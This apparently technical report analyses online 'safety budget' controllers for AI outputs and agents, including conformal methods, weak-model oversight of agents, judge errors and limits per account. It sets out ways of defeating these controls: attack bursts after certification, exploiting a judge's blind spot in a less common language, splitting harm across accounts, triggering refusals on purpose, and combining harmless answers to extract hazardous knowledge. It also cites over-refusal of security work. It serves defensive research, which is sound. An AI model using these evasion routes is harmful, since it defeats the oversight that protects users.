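Some forecasting methods come with a guarantee for every interval of time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the clearest example, Strongly Adaptive Online Conformal Prediction (SAOCP). SAOCP's guarantee is about regret, which is different from the number of errors.

In this setting, the forecaster chooses the half-width ŝ of an interval around a prediction. S is the smallest half-width that would have covered the true value. The loss is (1 − α)(S − ŝ) if the interval is too narrow and α(ŝ − S) if it is too wide. With α = 1%, a shortfall therefore adds 99 times as much loss as an excess of the same size. Regret is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single half-width chosen after seeing all the data.

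A method can have low regret over a long period and still do badly for part of it. To prevent this, SAOCP runs many simple trackers at once, each of which adjusts its own half-width. It starts a new tracker at every step. Most run for only a few steps, while a few run for hundreds or thousands. SAOCP averages their half-widths, giving more weight to trackers with low recent losses. Trackers started after a sudden change aren't affected by earlier data, so the average can quickly shift towards them.

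If S never exceeds D and the stream has length T, Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the regret on every interval of length w is at most

15D√(w(log T + 1))

This regret bound holds for all window lengths at once, whereas an earlier method used for comparison achieves the same rate only for one length at a time. The regret per step shrinks as the window gets longer, but for short windows the bound is too large to be useful. With D = 1, T = 1,000,000 and a window of w = 1,000 steps, the bound is about 1,800, but with α = 1% the total loss over the window can't exceed 990. For these values of D, T and α, the bound is informative only when w is above roughly 3,400.

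Even a much smaller regret wouldn't limit the number of errors. Suppose the half-width needed is 0.501 at every step of a 1,000-step window, and the method uses 0.500. It makes 1,000 errors, but each loss is only about 0.001, so the total regret is about 1. Regret depends on how far off the threshold was, but a window limit applies to the number of errors, and a harmful answer counts as an error even if its score was just under the cut-off.

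A forecaster can also have an error rate exactly on target and still have high regret. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that alternates between empty and all-inclusive sets in the right proportion. Such forecasts would be worthless. They state that, without further assumptions, a bound on the error rate doesn't imply a bound on regret, or the reverse.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that SAOCP's error rate is close to the target on every interval, but only if the data follow sufficiently regular distributions that change little within the interval. An adversarial user can violate that condition by changing tactics. In tests on real data, SAOCP reduced local failures without eliminating them. On 4,227 daily time series with a target of 10% errors, they measured how far the error rate in the worst run of 20 forecasts was from the target. With one of the three forecasting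 models, the average gap was 61 percentage points for standard conformal prediction and 17 points for SAOCP.

### The cost in refusals

For the budget controller, the window limit is certain, and the uncertainty shifts to how many requests it will refuse. If requests are independent and each answer has the same probability p of being harmful, there is a simple formula for this. A harmful output takes up one unit of the budget until it leaves the window, much as a phone call occupies a line until it ends. The controller refuses while all k units are in use. The formula that A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for busy telephone exchanges therefore gives a close approximation to the share of requests refused:

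(a^k/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + ... + a^k/k!)

Here a = pw is the average number of harmful outputs that a window would contain without the controller. The table gives the result for k = 5 and w = 1,000.

| Chance that an answer is harmful | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Refusals reduce the system's usefulness negligibly as long as the average number of harmful outputs per window is well below k, but the loss rises steeply once the average passes k. The controller can therefore serve as a safeguard for a model that is already fairly safe, but a model that often produces harmful outputs would still be unusable with it.

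The same table shows the effect of an attack. If hostile users send 10% of the traffic and always get harmful answers, while everyone else's requests are harmless, then 1 answer in 10 is harmful and the controller refuses 95% of all requests, including those of innocent users. A filter that recognised the hostile requests and refused them first could prevent most of these refusals.

Without such a filter, no controller can guarantee the limit and also avoid heavy refusals. Suppose a user can predict when the controller will release an answer. Each time it will, the user sends a request that produces a harmful output, until there have been k of them. All other requests are harmless. The controller can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, so after k harmful outputs it must refuse for the rest of the window. It therefore answers at most k of the first w requests and refuses at least w − k.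 Answering every request would also have kept the limit, because at most k of them produce harmful outputs. With k = 5 and w = 1,000, at least 995 refusals are unnecessary in hindsight.

Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, proves a similar result for interval forecasts. The forecaster may miss a share α of the data points but must also keep its intervals short. Srinivas compares the forecaster with the best single interval chosen in hindsight, and asks how many points the forecaster must miss if its intervals are never more than μ times as long as that one.

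The proof uses data whose spread grows in phases. Take a million points, α = 1% and μ = 5. The forecaster may then miss 10,000 points. In the first phase of 10,000 points, the values lie between 0 and 0.00001. In each later phase the range is slightly more than ten times as wide, until in the sixth it runs from 0 to 1. During each phase, the forecaster has to guess what comes next:

- If the data are about to shrink to a tiny range for good, the current phase is an outlier. The best interval in hindsight ignores it and is very short. A forecaster that covered the phase has used an interval more than five times too long.
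- If the data go on spreading, a forecaster that didn't cover the phase has missed thousands of points.

To keep its intervals short in every case, the forecaster has to miss at least half of each phase. Over six phases this comes to 30,000 points, three times the number allowed. In general, this factor grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest scales in the data, divided by the logarithm of μ. The result holds even if the forecaster uses randomness and the data don't respond to what it does. Srinivas's result also means that a method like Gibbs and Candès's, whose error rate approaches α on any data, must sometimes use intervals far longer than necessary. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee on the error rate weaker than the usual one for exchangeable data, because it holds only on average over the stream.

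A very long interval resembles a refusal, since both avoid error by providing no useful information. The analogy is limited because an interval can be slightly too long, whereas the budget controller either answers or refuses. In both cases, the system must decide whether to be cautious before it is clear whether the problem will continue.

If the data are exchangeable, the difficulty largely disappears. Srinivas gives a method whose intervals are no longer than the best one in hindsight (down to a set minimum length) and whose error rate exceeds α by an amount that shrinks to zero. But no method can perform as well as possible on both exchangeable data and arbitrary sequences. A forecaster that keeps its intervals reasonably short on every sequence must miss more than a fraction α of points even on independent data, because it must always allow for the possibility that the data so far were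 outliers. The budget controller instead does well on independent data and poorly against an attacker. When 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful and requests are independent, it refuses only 0.3% of requests, but a determined attacker can make it refuse nearly all of them.

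## Experiments with running safety budgets on streams of requests

The budget controller needs a correct label for every output, and under attack it refuses almost everything. Researchers have tested other methods of keeping a running budget of failures, using streams of questions, prompts and actions. The tests show how much these systems still release and how they perform when labels are scarce.

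### Evidence that accumulates like winnings

Khosravi and Huo designed Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) for cases like the hospital whose contract caps failures at 5% of released answers. A verifier, such as a program that checks drug doses against a set of rules, marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The model answers each question five times, and the system assigns the majority answer higher confidence when more of the five agree. It withholds the answer if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. CSA searches 15 thresholds for the loosest one that keeps failures within the budget α.

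For each threshold, CSA keeps an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, answer by answer, that the threshold is safe. Each answer that the threshold would release multiplies the money by

1 − λX

Here λ is the size of the bet, and X is 1 − α if the answer fails and −α if it passes. Answers that the threshold would withhold leave the money unchanged.

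With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the money by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of the answers fail, the average factor is

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

so the gambler breaks even on average. If more than 5% fail, the gambler loses on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the threshold is safe.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce such winnings. If the money starts at 1, never goes below zero and can't be expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/δ. The expected final amount is at least 1/δ times the chance of getting there, and it can't be more than 1. The bound holds however many times the evidence is checked, so CSA can check it after each answer. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant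 result would produce false positives far too often.

In the experiments, CSA certifies a threshold once the threshold's e-process reaches 150. An unsafe threshold has at most a 1 in 150 chance of being certified, so the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold among the 15 candidates is at most 10%. CSA releases answers according to the loosest certified threshold and refuses everything if no threshold is certified. The verifier also checks withheld answers, so evidence can build up before CSA has released anything.

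With λ = 0.5, it takes 203 passes in a row to reach 150, and each failure cancels about 26 passes. Khosravi and Huo instead calculate λ from the record so far, which makes the bets very small when the budget is tight. Even with no failures, their formula needs about 1,800 passes for α = 5% and about 80 for α = 20%. Labelled examples from before deployment can supply part of the record.

### What a certificate allows later

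Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers never exceeds

α + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N, where L = log(1/δ) + log log(eN + e)

N is the number of answers released so far. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is 1 and δ is 10%, the square-root term alone adds about 9 percentage points after 500 answers and 2 points after 10,000. The bound is cumulative and covers only failures that the verifier marks.

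The theorem also depends on three assumptions:

- The developer fixes the model and the confidence score before each round, and updates them only after it.
- Loosening the threshold never lowers the failure rate among released answers.
- A threshold that is safe now stays safe. (A version of the theorem allows some drift and adds it to the bound.)

The assumption that safe thresholds stay safe matters most for bursts. In the basic version of CSA, certificates never expire, so the threshold can loosen over time but never tighten. Suppose a user waits until CSA has certified a loose threshold, then sends questions on which the model is confidently wrong. CSA releases all of those answers, however many failures the verifier reports, whereas the budget controller would have stopped after k failures.

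While the assumptions hold, the proof supports a window limit that Khosravi and Huo don't state. If every threshold in use is safe, the chance that the next request leads to a released failure is at most α, whatever happened before, which is the condition the window calculation needs. With α = 5%, windows of 1,000 requests and a stream of a million, the calculation gives a limit of 87 failures per window with 95% probability, as long as CSA hasn't certified an unsafe threshold. But an adaptive user can push the chance of failure far above α, and neither the theorem nor this limit applies in that case.

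A second version of CSA deals with outdated certificates by dividing the stream into epochs. At the start of each epoch it cancels all certificates and collects new evidence, which takes about 100 to 400 rounds. Khosravi and Huo recommend epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or 200 to 500 if the developer updates the model often.

The resets help only a little against later bursts. If an epoch lasts 1,000 rounds and certification takes 100, an attack that begins right after certification can produce 900 failures in a row. If the attack continues into the next epoch, the verifier detects the failures and CSA certifies nothing. But a user who behaves well until CSA has issued new certificates can then attack again. The formal guarantee for this version doesn't cover either attack, because it assumes that the loosest safe threshold drops by at most one step within an epoch.

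After each reset, CSA also requires more evidence in the new epoch to keep the total chance of a false certificate below δ. With bets of the same size, certifying a threshold in the thousandth epoch takes about 3.5 times as many passes as in the first.

### How much the system released

Khosravi and Huo ran CSA on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Without any filter, the models failed on 5% to 34% of the questions. They tested each set at six budgets from 5% to 30%, with ten random orders per budget, and CSA had no violations in any of the 480 streams. For each set, they also chose the budget that made the comparison with other methods most informative. At these budgets, CSA released between 29% and 72% of the answers, while Gibbs and Candès's method and SAOCP broke the cap in every stream. Neither of those methods guarantees that the running total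 of failures will stay under a cap at every moment.

The absence of violations is partly due to CSA releasing nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and budget, which meant that 150 of the 480 streams could not have broken the cap. At a 5% budget, as in the hospital example, it refused every question in all four medical sets. It released answers at that budget only in the grade-school mathematics set, where the model failed just 5% of the time without CSA.

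The streams also contained few bursts. Each stream repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, with a model that didn't change. The count of violations started only after 500 released answers, so it would have missed the early cluster of failures that most worries the hospital.

A harder test used 160 streams in 16 settings. Most settings arranged the questions to cause trouble, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones, but three kept a random order. CSA again never broke the cap, but it refused everything in 9 settings. Ordinary conformal risk control, with a threshold fixed in advance, also refused everything in 9 settings and broke the cap in 36 streams. Gibbs and Candès's method always released some answers but broke the cap in 135 streams. The researchers arranged the questions beforehand, so the test doesn't cover people who adapt their questions to the answers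 they get.

In the third test, the models kept learning during the stream. After every 100 questions, the developers retrained the model on its own verified answers. Five pairs of model and question set produced 10,300 live rounds. Khosravi and Huo replayed these in shuffled order to make 100 streams. With budgets of 15% to 40%, CSA released at least half of the answers in each case, and Khosravi and Huo report no violations.

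For one of the five pairs, a mathematics model with a budget of 40%, the test allowed for the slack in the theorem. In at least one stream, failures reached 57.7% of all released answers at some point after the first 500. Among 500 answers, that would be about 289 failures, where a strict cap allows 200. Khosravi and Huo didn't count this as a violation. By the end of the streams, the average failure rate had fallen to 32.2%, which is within the budget.

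### Budgets for agents that act

An agent's failures can be harder to undo than a wrong answer, so a controller for agents needs a safe action to fall back on. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), in which weaker models watch over a stronger agent. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. The overseers score each action too, and CCO adds up how far their scores differ from those of the fallback. It then picks the action with the highest value of

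usefulness − λ × difference from the fallback

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. After each action, CCO raises λ if the action did harm and lowers it slightly if not, which is the fixed-step rule again. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target α or stays below it for any sequence of situations, if the fallback is harmless and a large enough λ always leads the agent to choose it.

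One experiment tested CCO on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and the one with the most effort behind it had a 50% chance of containing a vulnerability that the researchers had told the agent to insert. Ten calls to a smaller model served as overseers, and each call saw the patch and four random files. CCO deployed a vulnerable patch for 5.0% of the problems with a target of 5%, and for 17.0% with a target of 20%, compared with 55.0% without oversight. Oversight also reduced the share of problems the agent solved, from 29.0% without it to 14.3% at the 5% target. Always using the fallback, the patch with the least effort behind it, solved 12.0%. In a text adventure game with moral choices, violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%.

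In the coding test, λ couldn't fall below 0, so a long harmless stretch didn't build up unlimited credit. Adding up the updates over a window, as for the other fixed-step rules, then gives at most

αw + λ_safe/η + 1

harmful actions in any w. Here η is the step size and λ_safe is a level at which the agent never chooses a harmful action. This level depends on the overseers. Suppose that every vulnerable patch changed their ten scores by a total of at least 0.5 compared with the fallback. Since usefulness in this test differed by at most 1, a λ of 2 would be enough. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, the limit would be 12 vulnerable patches in any 100. If the overseers can't distinguish some vulnerable patch from the fallback, no value of λ is high enough and the limit disappears.

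CCO learns about harm only after it has happened, and Overman and Bayati say that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a method, TAS, that checks the budget before each step. A task starts with a fixed budget of risk, which all its steps share. Before each step, TAS does the following:

1. It draws several possible outputs for the proposed action, and a scorer that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each a cost.
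2. It takes a weighted average of only the highest costs, with the most weight on the worst.
3. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the agent proceeds and TAS deducts the cost of the step. Otherwise, TAS rejects the action and tries alternatives. If several in a row fail, it ends the task with a safe reply.

A risky early step therefore leaves less room for risk later in the same task. The budget resets with each task, so TAS limits risk within a task but not over a window that covers many tasks.

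Pan and colleagues don't prove a bound on the harm done, and sampling can easily miss a rare outcome. If an action has a 1% chance of a disastrous result and TAS draws ten samples, there is about a 90% chance that none of them shows it.

They tested TAS against several kinds of attack, with four language models. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | With TAS |
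|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in text that a tool returns | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| A hidden trigger that sets off planted behaviour | 85.2% | 35.2% |

The agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as without a defence. When the researchers removed the budget, the average success rate for malicious prompts rose to 85.5%. With a single sample per step, it was 75.5%, hardly better than no defence, so most of the benefit depends on repeated sampling. The researchers didn't compare the shared budget with a separate limit for each step, so the ablation doesn't show how much sharing the budget contributes. Since 45% of the malicious prompts still succeeded, an agent can stay within its budget of estimated risk and still do what an attacker wants.

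### When nobody checks the released outputs

CSA and CCO learn regularly from labels, but careful labels can be slow to produce. Khosravi and Huo tried a language model judge that took 3.16 seconds per answer, or about an hour and three quarters for 2,000 answers. Checking only a random tenth of the answers cut this to about ten minutes.

If the system checks a random sample of answers, it can make up for the missing labels by giving more weight to the ones it has. With a tenth of the answers checked, each label counts ten times. Khosravi and Huo prove that CSA's guarantee still holds, but certification takes longer. In a test with an exact verifier and a budget of 40%, the first certificate took 70 rounds with full checking and 705 rounds with a tenth of the labels. The running failure rate exceeded the cap in 1 of 20 streams with full checking and in 6 of 20 with sparse checking. This result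 doesn't contradict the proof, because the test used few streams and the theorem allows both slack and a 20% chance of failure at δ = 10%.

When labels are sparse, the budget controller's limit holds only with some probability. Suppose k = 5, a reviewer checks each output with 10% probability, and labels arrive immediately. A user who gets a harmful output on every request will receive 50 of them on average by the time the controller has counted five. About one such attack in 20 will yield more than 89. These numbers could be higher if the user can tell which outputs the reviewer will check.

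*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that gets no feedback on whether the predictions it releases are right. In each round, the system can either release a prediction or request the correct label. A prompt-screening service works this way if a small model classifies most prompts and passes a few to a human, because the human labels only the prompts that the small model didn't classify.

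Their method, OCPQ, predicts a set of possible labels, such as "safe" and "fraud", and the prediction is correct if the set includes the right one. A threshold determines how large the set is. In a stream of T rounds, OCPQ asks for a label at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them. Each label shows how all the thresholds would have done in that round, including those that OCPQ wasn't using. It then favours thresholds that would have given small, correct sets. The expected share of rounds with a correct prediction is at least

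β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3)

where β is a setting between 0 and 1 and M is the number of thresholds. A round in which the system asks for a label counts as an error.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial ones, which people or models had reworded to disguise unsafe requests. The classifier labelled each prompt as "safe" or as one of 13 kinds of risk. It had trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on adversarial ones. OCPQ queried about 5% of the labels. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, its sets averaged three labels and included the right one for 72.1% of the adversarial prompts. Gibbs and Candès's method, which uses every label, achieved the same accuracy with somewhat smaller sets.

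The guarantee is much weaker than these results. For 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, the bound is about β − 0.25, so it guarantees only 75% even with β = 1. That figure is also an average over OCPQ's random choices. For 95% confidence in a single run, the other bound guarantees only about 23%. Reducing the shortfall in the expected share to one percentage point would require a stream of about 105 million prompts, and even then the errors could all occur in a row.

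The proof also assumes that users fix all their requests in advance. They may know the classifier and the algorithm, but they can't respond to what the system does, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who rewords a prompt after a refusal. The guarantee also covers only the classification of prompts, and a model can give a harmful answer to a prompt that the classifier has correctly labelled safe.

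If nobody ever checks released outputs, random queries can still give an estimate of how often harm occurs. But to guarantee a window limit, a budget controller would have to treat every release as harmful, as it can when labels arrive late.

### What a judge's errors do

Labels can also be wrong, and a false alarm uses up a unit of the budget just as real harm does. The same formula therefore applies. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and the budget is 5 per 1,000 requests, the controller will refuse about 56% of all requests, even if the model never produces a harmful output.

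Harmful outputs that the judge misses are more dangerous. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the harmful outputs in a test, and the controller allows at most five flagged outputs in any 1,000 requests. The effect of the other 20% depends on why the judge misses them.

If the judge misses each harmful output with a 20% chance, independently of the others, the misses add little harm. A user who gets a harmful output on every request will receive 6.25 on average by the fifth flag, and more than 9 in only about 2% of attacks.

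But the judge may get the same test result of 80% by catching every kind of harm except one, which made up 20% of the test. It might recognise harmful instructions in English and miss them in a less common language. A user who discovers this can send 1,000 requests in that language and get 1,000 harmful outputs. The judge flags none of them, so the controller never refuses, and the record shows no breach of the limit.

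Existing tests of judge errors mostly use errors that don't threaten the safety budget. Khosravi and Huo flipped up to 20% of the verifier's labels at random in a simulation with a 30% budget. Failures stayed within the budget, while the share of answers released fell from 60% to 35%. Random flips make a good system look worse than it is. If 5% of answers really fail, flipping a fifth of all labels makes 23% appear to fail, so CSA withholds more answers. Overman and Bayati prove that their guarantee holds when errors average out to zero, but a judge that always misses one kind of harm makes errors in one direction. Pan and colleagues report that TAS still works when the scorer misclassifies 10% of cases, but this doesn't show what happens if an attacker chooses those cases.

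A limit on flagged outputs can also limit harmful outputs if the judge has a known minimum detection rate. Suppose the judge has at least an 80% chance of flagging each harmful output, whatever the output and whatever came before. Then the chance that 21 harmful outputs in a row, ignoring harmless ones between them, produce five or fewer flags is at most 1 in 21 million. The chance that this happens anywhere in a million requests is below 5%. Over those million requests, a limit of five flagged outputs per 1,000 requests therefore implies a limit of 20 harmful ones per 1,000, with at least 95% probability.

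Establishing this worst case for the judge raises the same difficulties as establishing p for the model. The developer also needs examples of harm that the judge missed, and has to find them with a better judge, such as a panel of experts.

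## Harm spread over many requests and accounts

The operator has to choose which stream of requests a window limit applies to. The stream can be all the traffic to a service, the requests from one account, or the messages in one conversation. The choice affects how much harm a group of accounts can do together and who gets refused when the limit is reached.

### Limits for accounts and limits for all traffic

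Suppose each account may receive at most five harmful outputs in any 1,000 of its own requests. If 200 accounts each receive five, and the requests that produce them arrive consecutively, the 1,000 harmful outputs fill a window of 1,000 requests in the overall traffic, although no account has broken its limit. In general, a limit of k per account allows up to kM harmful outputs across M accounts.

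Over a longer period, M accounts that send T requests between them can receive at most

kT/w + kM

harmful outputs. This is the cumulative bound for a single window limit, added up over the accounts. For a million requests with k = 5 and w = 1,000, the first term is 5,000, and 200 accounts add another 1,000. But if the million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, half of all the outputs can be harmful. An account that sends only five requests can never exceed its limit, whatever it receives. Limits per conversation are weaker still, because most conversations are much shorter than 1,000 requests and anyone can start a new one for free.

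A single limit on all traffic closes this gap. If the whole service can produce at most five harmful outputs in any 1,000 requests, an attacker gains nothing from extra accounts. But one user can now use up the budget for everyone. A service that receives ten requests a second gets 1,000 requests every 100 seconds. A user who gets five harmful outputs in each 100 seconds, each as soon as the budget allows it, can make the budget controller refuse nearly all other requests. This takes 4,320 harmful outputs a day, or 0.5% of the traffic.

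The operator can combine the two limits, for example 5 per 1,000 for each account and 50 per 1,000 for the service. One account can then use only a tenth of the shared budget in any window, so an attacker needs at least ten accounts to exhaust it. Each account must also send 1,000 requests before it gets its full allowance back. Even if the attacker's accounts sent all the traffic, they would average only about five harmful outputs per 1,000 requests in the long run. To keep the shared budget empty, the attacker would need ten new accounts every 100 seconds, or 8,640 a day. The drawback is that this arrangement allows ten times as many harmful outputs in total as a service-wide limit of 5 per 1,000.

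Providers already respond to abuse at more than one level. If suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may restrict a single end user or the whole organisation through which that person uses the model. It tells end users apart using identifiers supplied by the organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers partly because they make it less likely that one person's misuse disrupts access for everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks organisations to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Microsoft analyses abuse both per user and per Azure resource, the unit through which a customer runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. For each user, Microsoft shows the customer the number and share of abusive requests, and how an abuse score has changed over a chosen period. Thresholds like these trigger a response to abuse but do not guarantee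 a maximum number of harmful outputs.

### Refusals triggered on purpose

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) shows that attackers can use a model's safeguards to deny service to its users. In one attack, inserting about 30 characters of seemingly innocent text into the template that a victim's software adds to each request made Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, block over 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needs access to the victim's software and, for this result, to the filter's parameters. In a different attack, training ChatGPT on 20 corrupted examples made it refuse 78% of users' prompts.

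Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, attacked systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They planted documents that made the model treat a harmless question as risky and refuse it. The attack worked to varying degrees on nine models, including GPT-5.2, and the researchers didn't need to test the documents on the target system first. They attribute this to similarities between developers' rules about what to refuse. Each document blocks only one question, so the attack doesn't shut down a whole service.

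A shared budget could make such attacks more damaging. False alarms also count against the budget, so an attacker could use it up from an ordinary account, without tampering with anyone's software or documents, if they found harmless requests whose answers the judge reliably flags. No one appears to have published a test of this on a language model.

Account limits confine refusals to the account that caused them, but some innocent users would still lose access. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse people who defend computer systems, and reports refusal rates of 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for malware analysis. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, and explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. If a judge had a similar bias and wrongly flagged one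 in ten outputs for a security analyst, a limit of five flagged outputs per 1,000 on that account would make the controller refuse about 95% of the analyst's requests.

### Sharing a budget among strangers

The closest tested example of a shared budget under attack comes from online advertising. Web browsers may soon help advertisers measure which adverts lead to purchases, under a draft standard called Attribution. Each answer reveals a little about the user, so the browser keeps a privacy budget and stops giving informative answers when the budget runs out. The draft originally relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets don't provide the privacy they are supposed to, even if the advertisers don't cooperate, because one advertiser's results can influence the data that another sees. A global budget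 shared by all advertisers fixes this, but anyone who registers enough web domains can use it up.

Tholoniat and colleagues simulated such an attack on records of real advertising traffic. With a global budget and no other protection, the attack raised the median error in honest advertisers' measurements from 5.2% to 48.5%. Their system, Big Bird, gives each site a quota of the global budget and lets each deliberate action by the user, such as a click, bring in only two new sites. The attacker therefore needs many actions by real people, which are much harder to get than domain names. With Big Bird, the median error under the same attack was 5.5%.

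Quotas that were too small raised the error to 14.0% even without an attack, and quotas that were too large let the attacker again drain much of the budget. An attacker who knew every remaining quota exactly still raised the error to 28.6%. Tholoniat and colleagues also considered capping how much of the budget anyone could use within a short time window. They rejected the idea because an attacker could use the budget slowly enough to stay under the cap, and if the window were longer, an attacker could exhaust the cap itself.

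An operator of a language model could divide a harm budget in a similar way. Suppose the limit is 50 harmful outputs in any 1,000 requests, with 40 reserved for established accounts and 10 for new ones. If an attacker opens thousands of new accounts and uses up their share, the controller refuses further requests from new accounts, including those of honest users, but continues to serve established ones. The division fails if the attacker can obtain established accounts cheaply.

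### Harmless answers that add up

All these limits count harmful outputs, so they can miss harm that isn't in any individual output. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite people who used language models throughout the process of applying for jobs under false identities. Most of their requests were for ordinary office writing, and a judge seeing only one answer would have had no reason to object.

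A user can end up with something dangerous from answers that are each harmless on their own. Every label is then 0, so the count in every window is 0, which satisfies even a limit of k = 0. The budget controller therefore never refuses. A better judge of single outputs doesn't help, because the labels are already correct.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the user has learned instead. They start from a set of malicious questions, each with a set of answers that contain knowledge the user should not get. Before using the model, the user gives each such answer some probability of being right, p_before. After a series of exchanges, the probability is p_after. The impermissible information leaked about that answer is

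p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

and the total for a question is the sum over its forbidden answers. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.02, because the user still doesn't believe the answer. Growing confidence in a permitted answer, including a wrong one, doesn't count.

They tested this measure with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, all of which a safety filter had flagged. A small attacker model tried to extract the answers from a larger model whose inputs and outputs passed through the same filter. The attacker either asked only harmless-looking questions or used PAIR to try to get a direct answer. With Llama-8B as the attacker, the harmless-looking questions leaked 0.59 on average in biology, compared with 0.28 for PAIR. They also leaked more in the other three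 comparisons, though one of these differences could easily have been chance.

The filter rarely flagged the attacks. With Llama-8B in biology, it flagged an average of 0.03 exchanges per attack, and a typical attack had six exchanges. A user could therefore make about 167 attacks in 1,000 requests and trigger about five flags. Even if the controller counted every flag as a harmful output, a budget of five per 1,000 would barely restrict this user.

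### A limit on accumulated information

Glukhov and colleagues define information censorship as a limit ε on the expected leakage over n exchanges. (They write k for the number of exchanges, but this report uses k for the window limit.) The limit must hold for every set of n questions and every starting belief in a specified set. The questions are fixed in advance, so the definition doesn't directly cover a user who adapts later questions to earlier answers.

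A system that doesn't remember earlier exchanges can still meet such a limit by restricting each answer. If each leaks at most ε₁ in expectation, n answers leak at most

nε₁ + a term for the dependence between answers

The second term matters because two answers can reveal a secret together even if neither reveals anything about it alone. Suppose one answer is a random number and the other is the same number plus the secret. Subtracting the first from the second recovers the secret, and the second term accounts for all of this leakage because neither answer is informative by itself. Glukhov and colleagues show that the term is zero if the answers are independent once the secret is known, which is not the case in this example.

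To keep each answer within ε₁, they describe a randomised mechanism based on a technique for protecting people's privacy in surveys. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise a safe reply, such as a blank. If L is the most that any single answer can leak in expectation, the mechanism sets

t = ε₁/L

or t = 1 if that ratio is above 1. A blank reveals nothing, because whether the user gets one depends only on chance. The expected leakage is therefore at most t × L, which is ε₁.

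If L is 2, roughly the leakage when a user goes from 10% to 90% confidence, and the total limit is 0.5 over ten exchanges, then with a dependence term of zero each exchange may leak 0.05. That makes t 0.025, so the system answers one request in 40. With the same limit over 100 exchanges, it answers one in 400. In both cases, the expected number of answers over the whole series is only 0.25.

Wherever the mechanism applies, it also reduces the model's usefulness to ordinary users to a fraction t of what it was, or 2.5% in the example with ten exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any system with a censorship bound can be. Under this limit, a system can still help people whose questions have little to do with dangerous knowledge, but it must be less useful to people such as vaccine researchers, who need much of the same information as an attacker.

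Setting t also requires a value for L, the worst case over every question and every starting belief. Nobody can test all of these, just as nobody can test every input to find a worst-case probability of harm.

A system can meet a limit on harmful outputs while breaking a limit on information, or the reverse. A series of answers that are each harmless stays within the window limit but may leak a lot of dangerous information, while a stream of abusive insults exceeds the window limit without leaking any. An old harmful output stops counting towards the window limit after w requests, but the user still has the information it contained. The censorship bound therefore covers a fixed number of exchanges and doesn't restart after each window.

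The two guarantees also differ in certainty. With correct and immediate labels, the budget controller always keeps the count within k. The censorship bound limits only the average leakage, so an expected leakage of 0.5 allows a one in four chance of leaking 2. A user with several accounts weakens both guarantees. If the provider applies the bound to each account separately, M accounts that pool their answers can leak M times as much, or even more because of the dependence between answers.

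### Defences that remember each user

A less drastic approach is to look for suspicious patterns across all of a user's requests. Brown and colleagues tested this, assuming that the provider can link those requests across separate conversations.

Brown and colleagues first wrote questions hard enough to make a strong model's help valuable. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. A weak model without safeguards usually got these wrong, and a strong model with safeguards refused them. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. Combining its answers to harmless-looking requests with a weak model's work raised this to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses may account for some of the correct answers.

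The measure of detection was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On single requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

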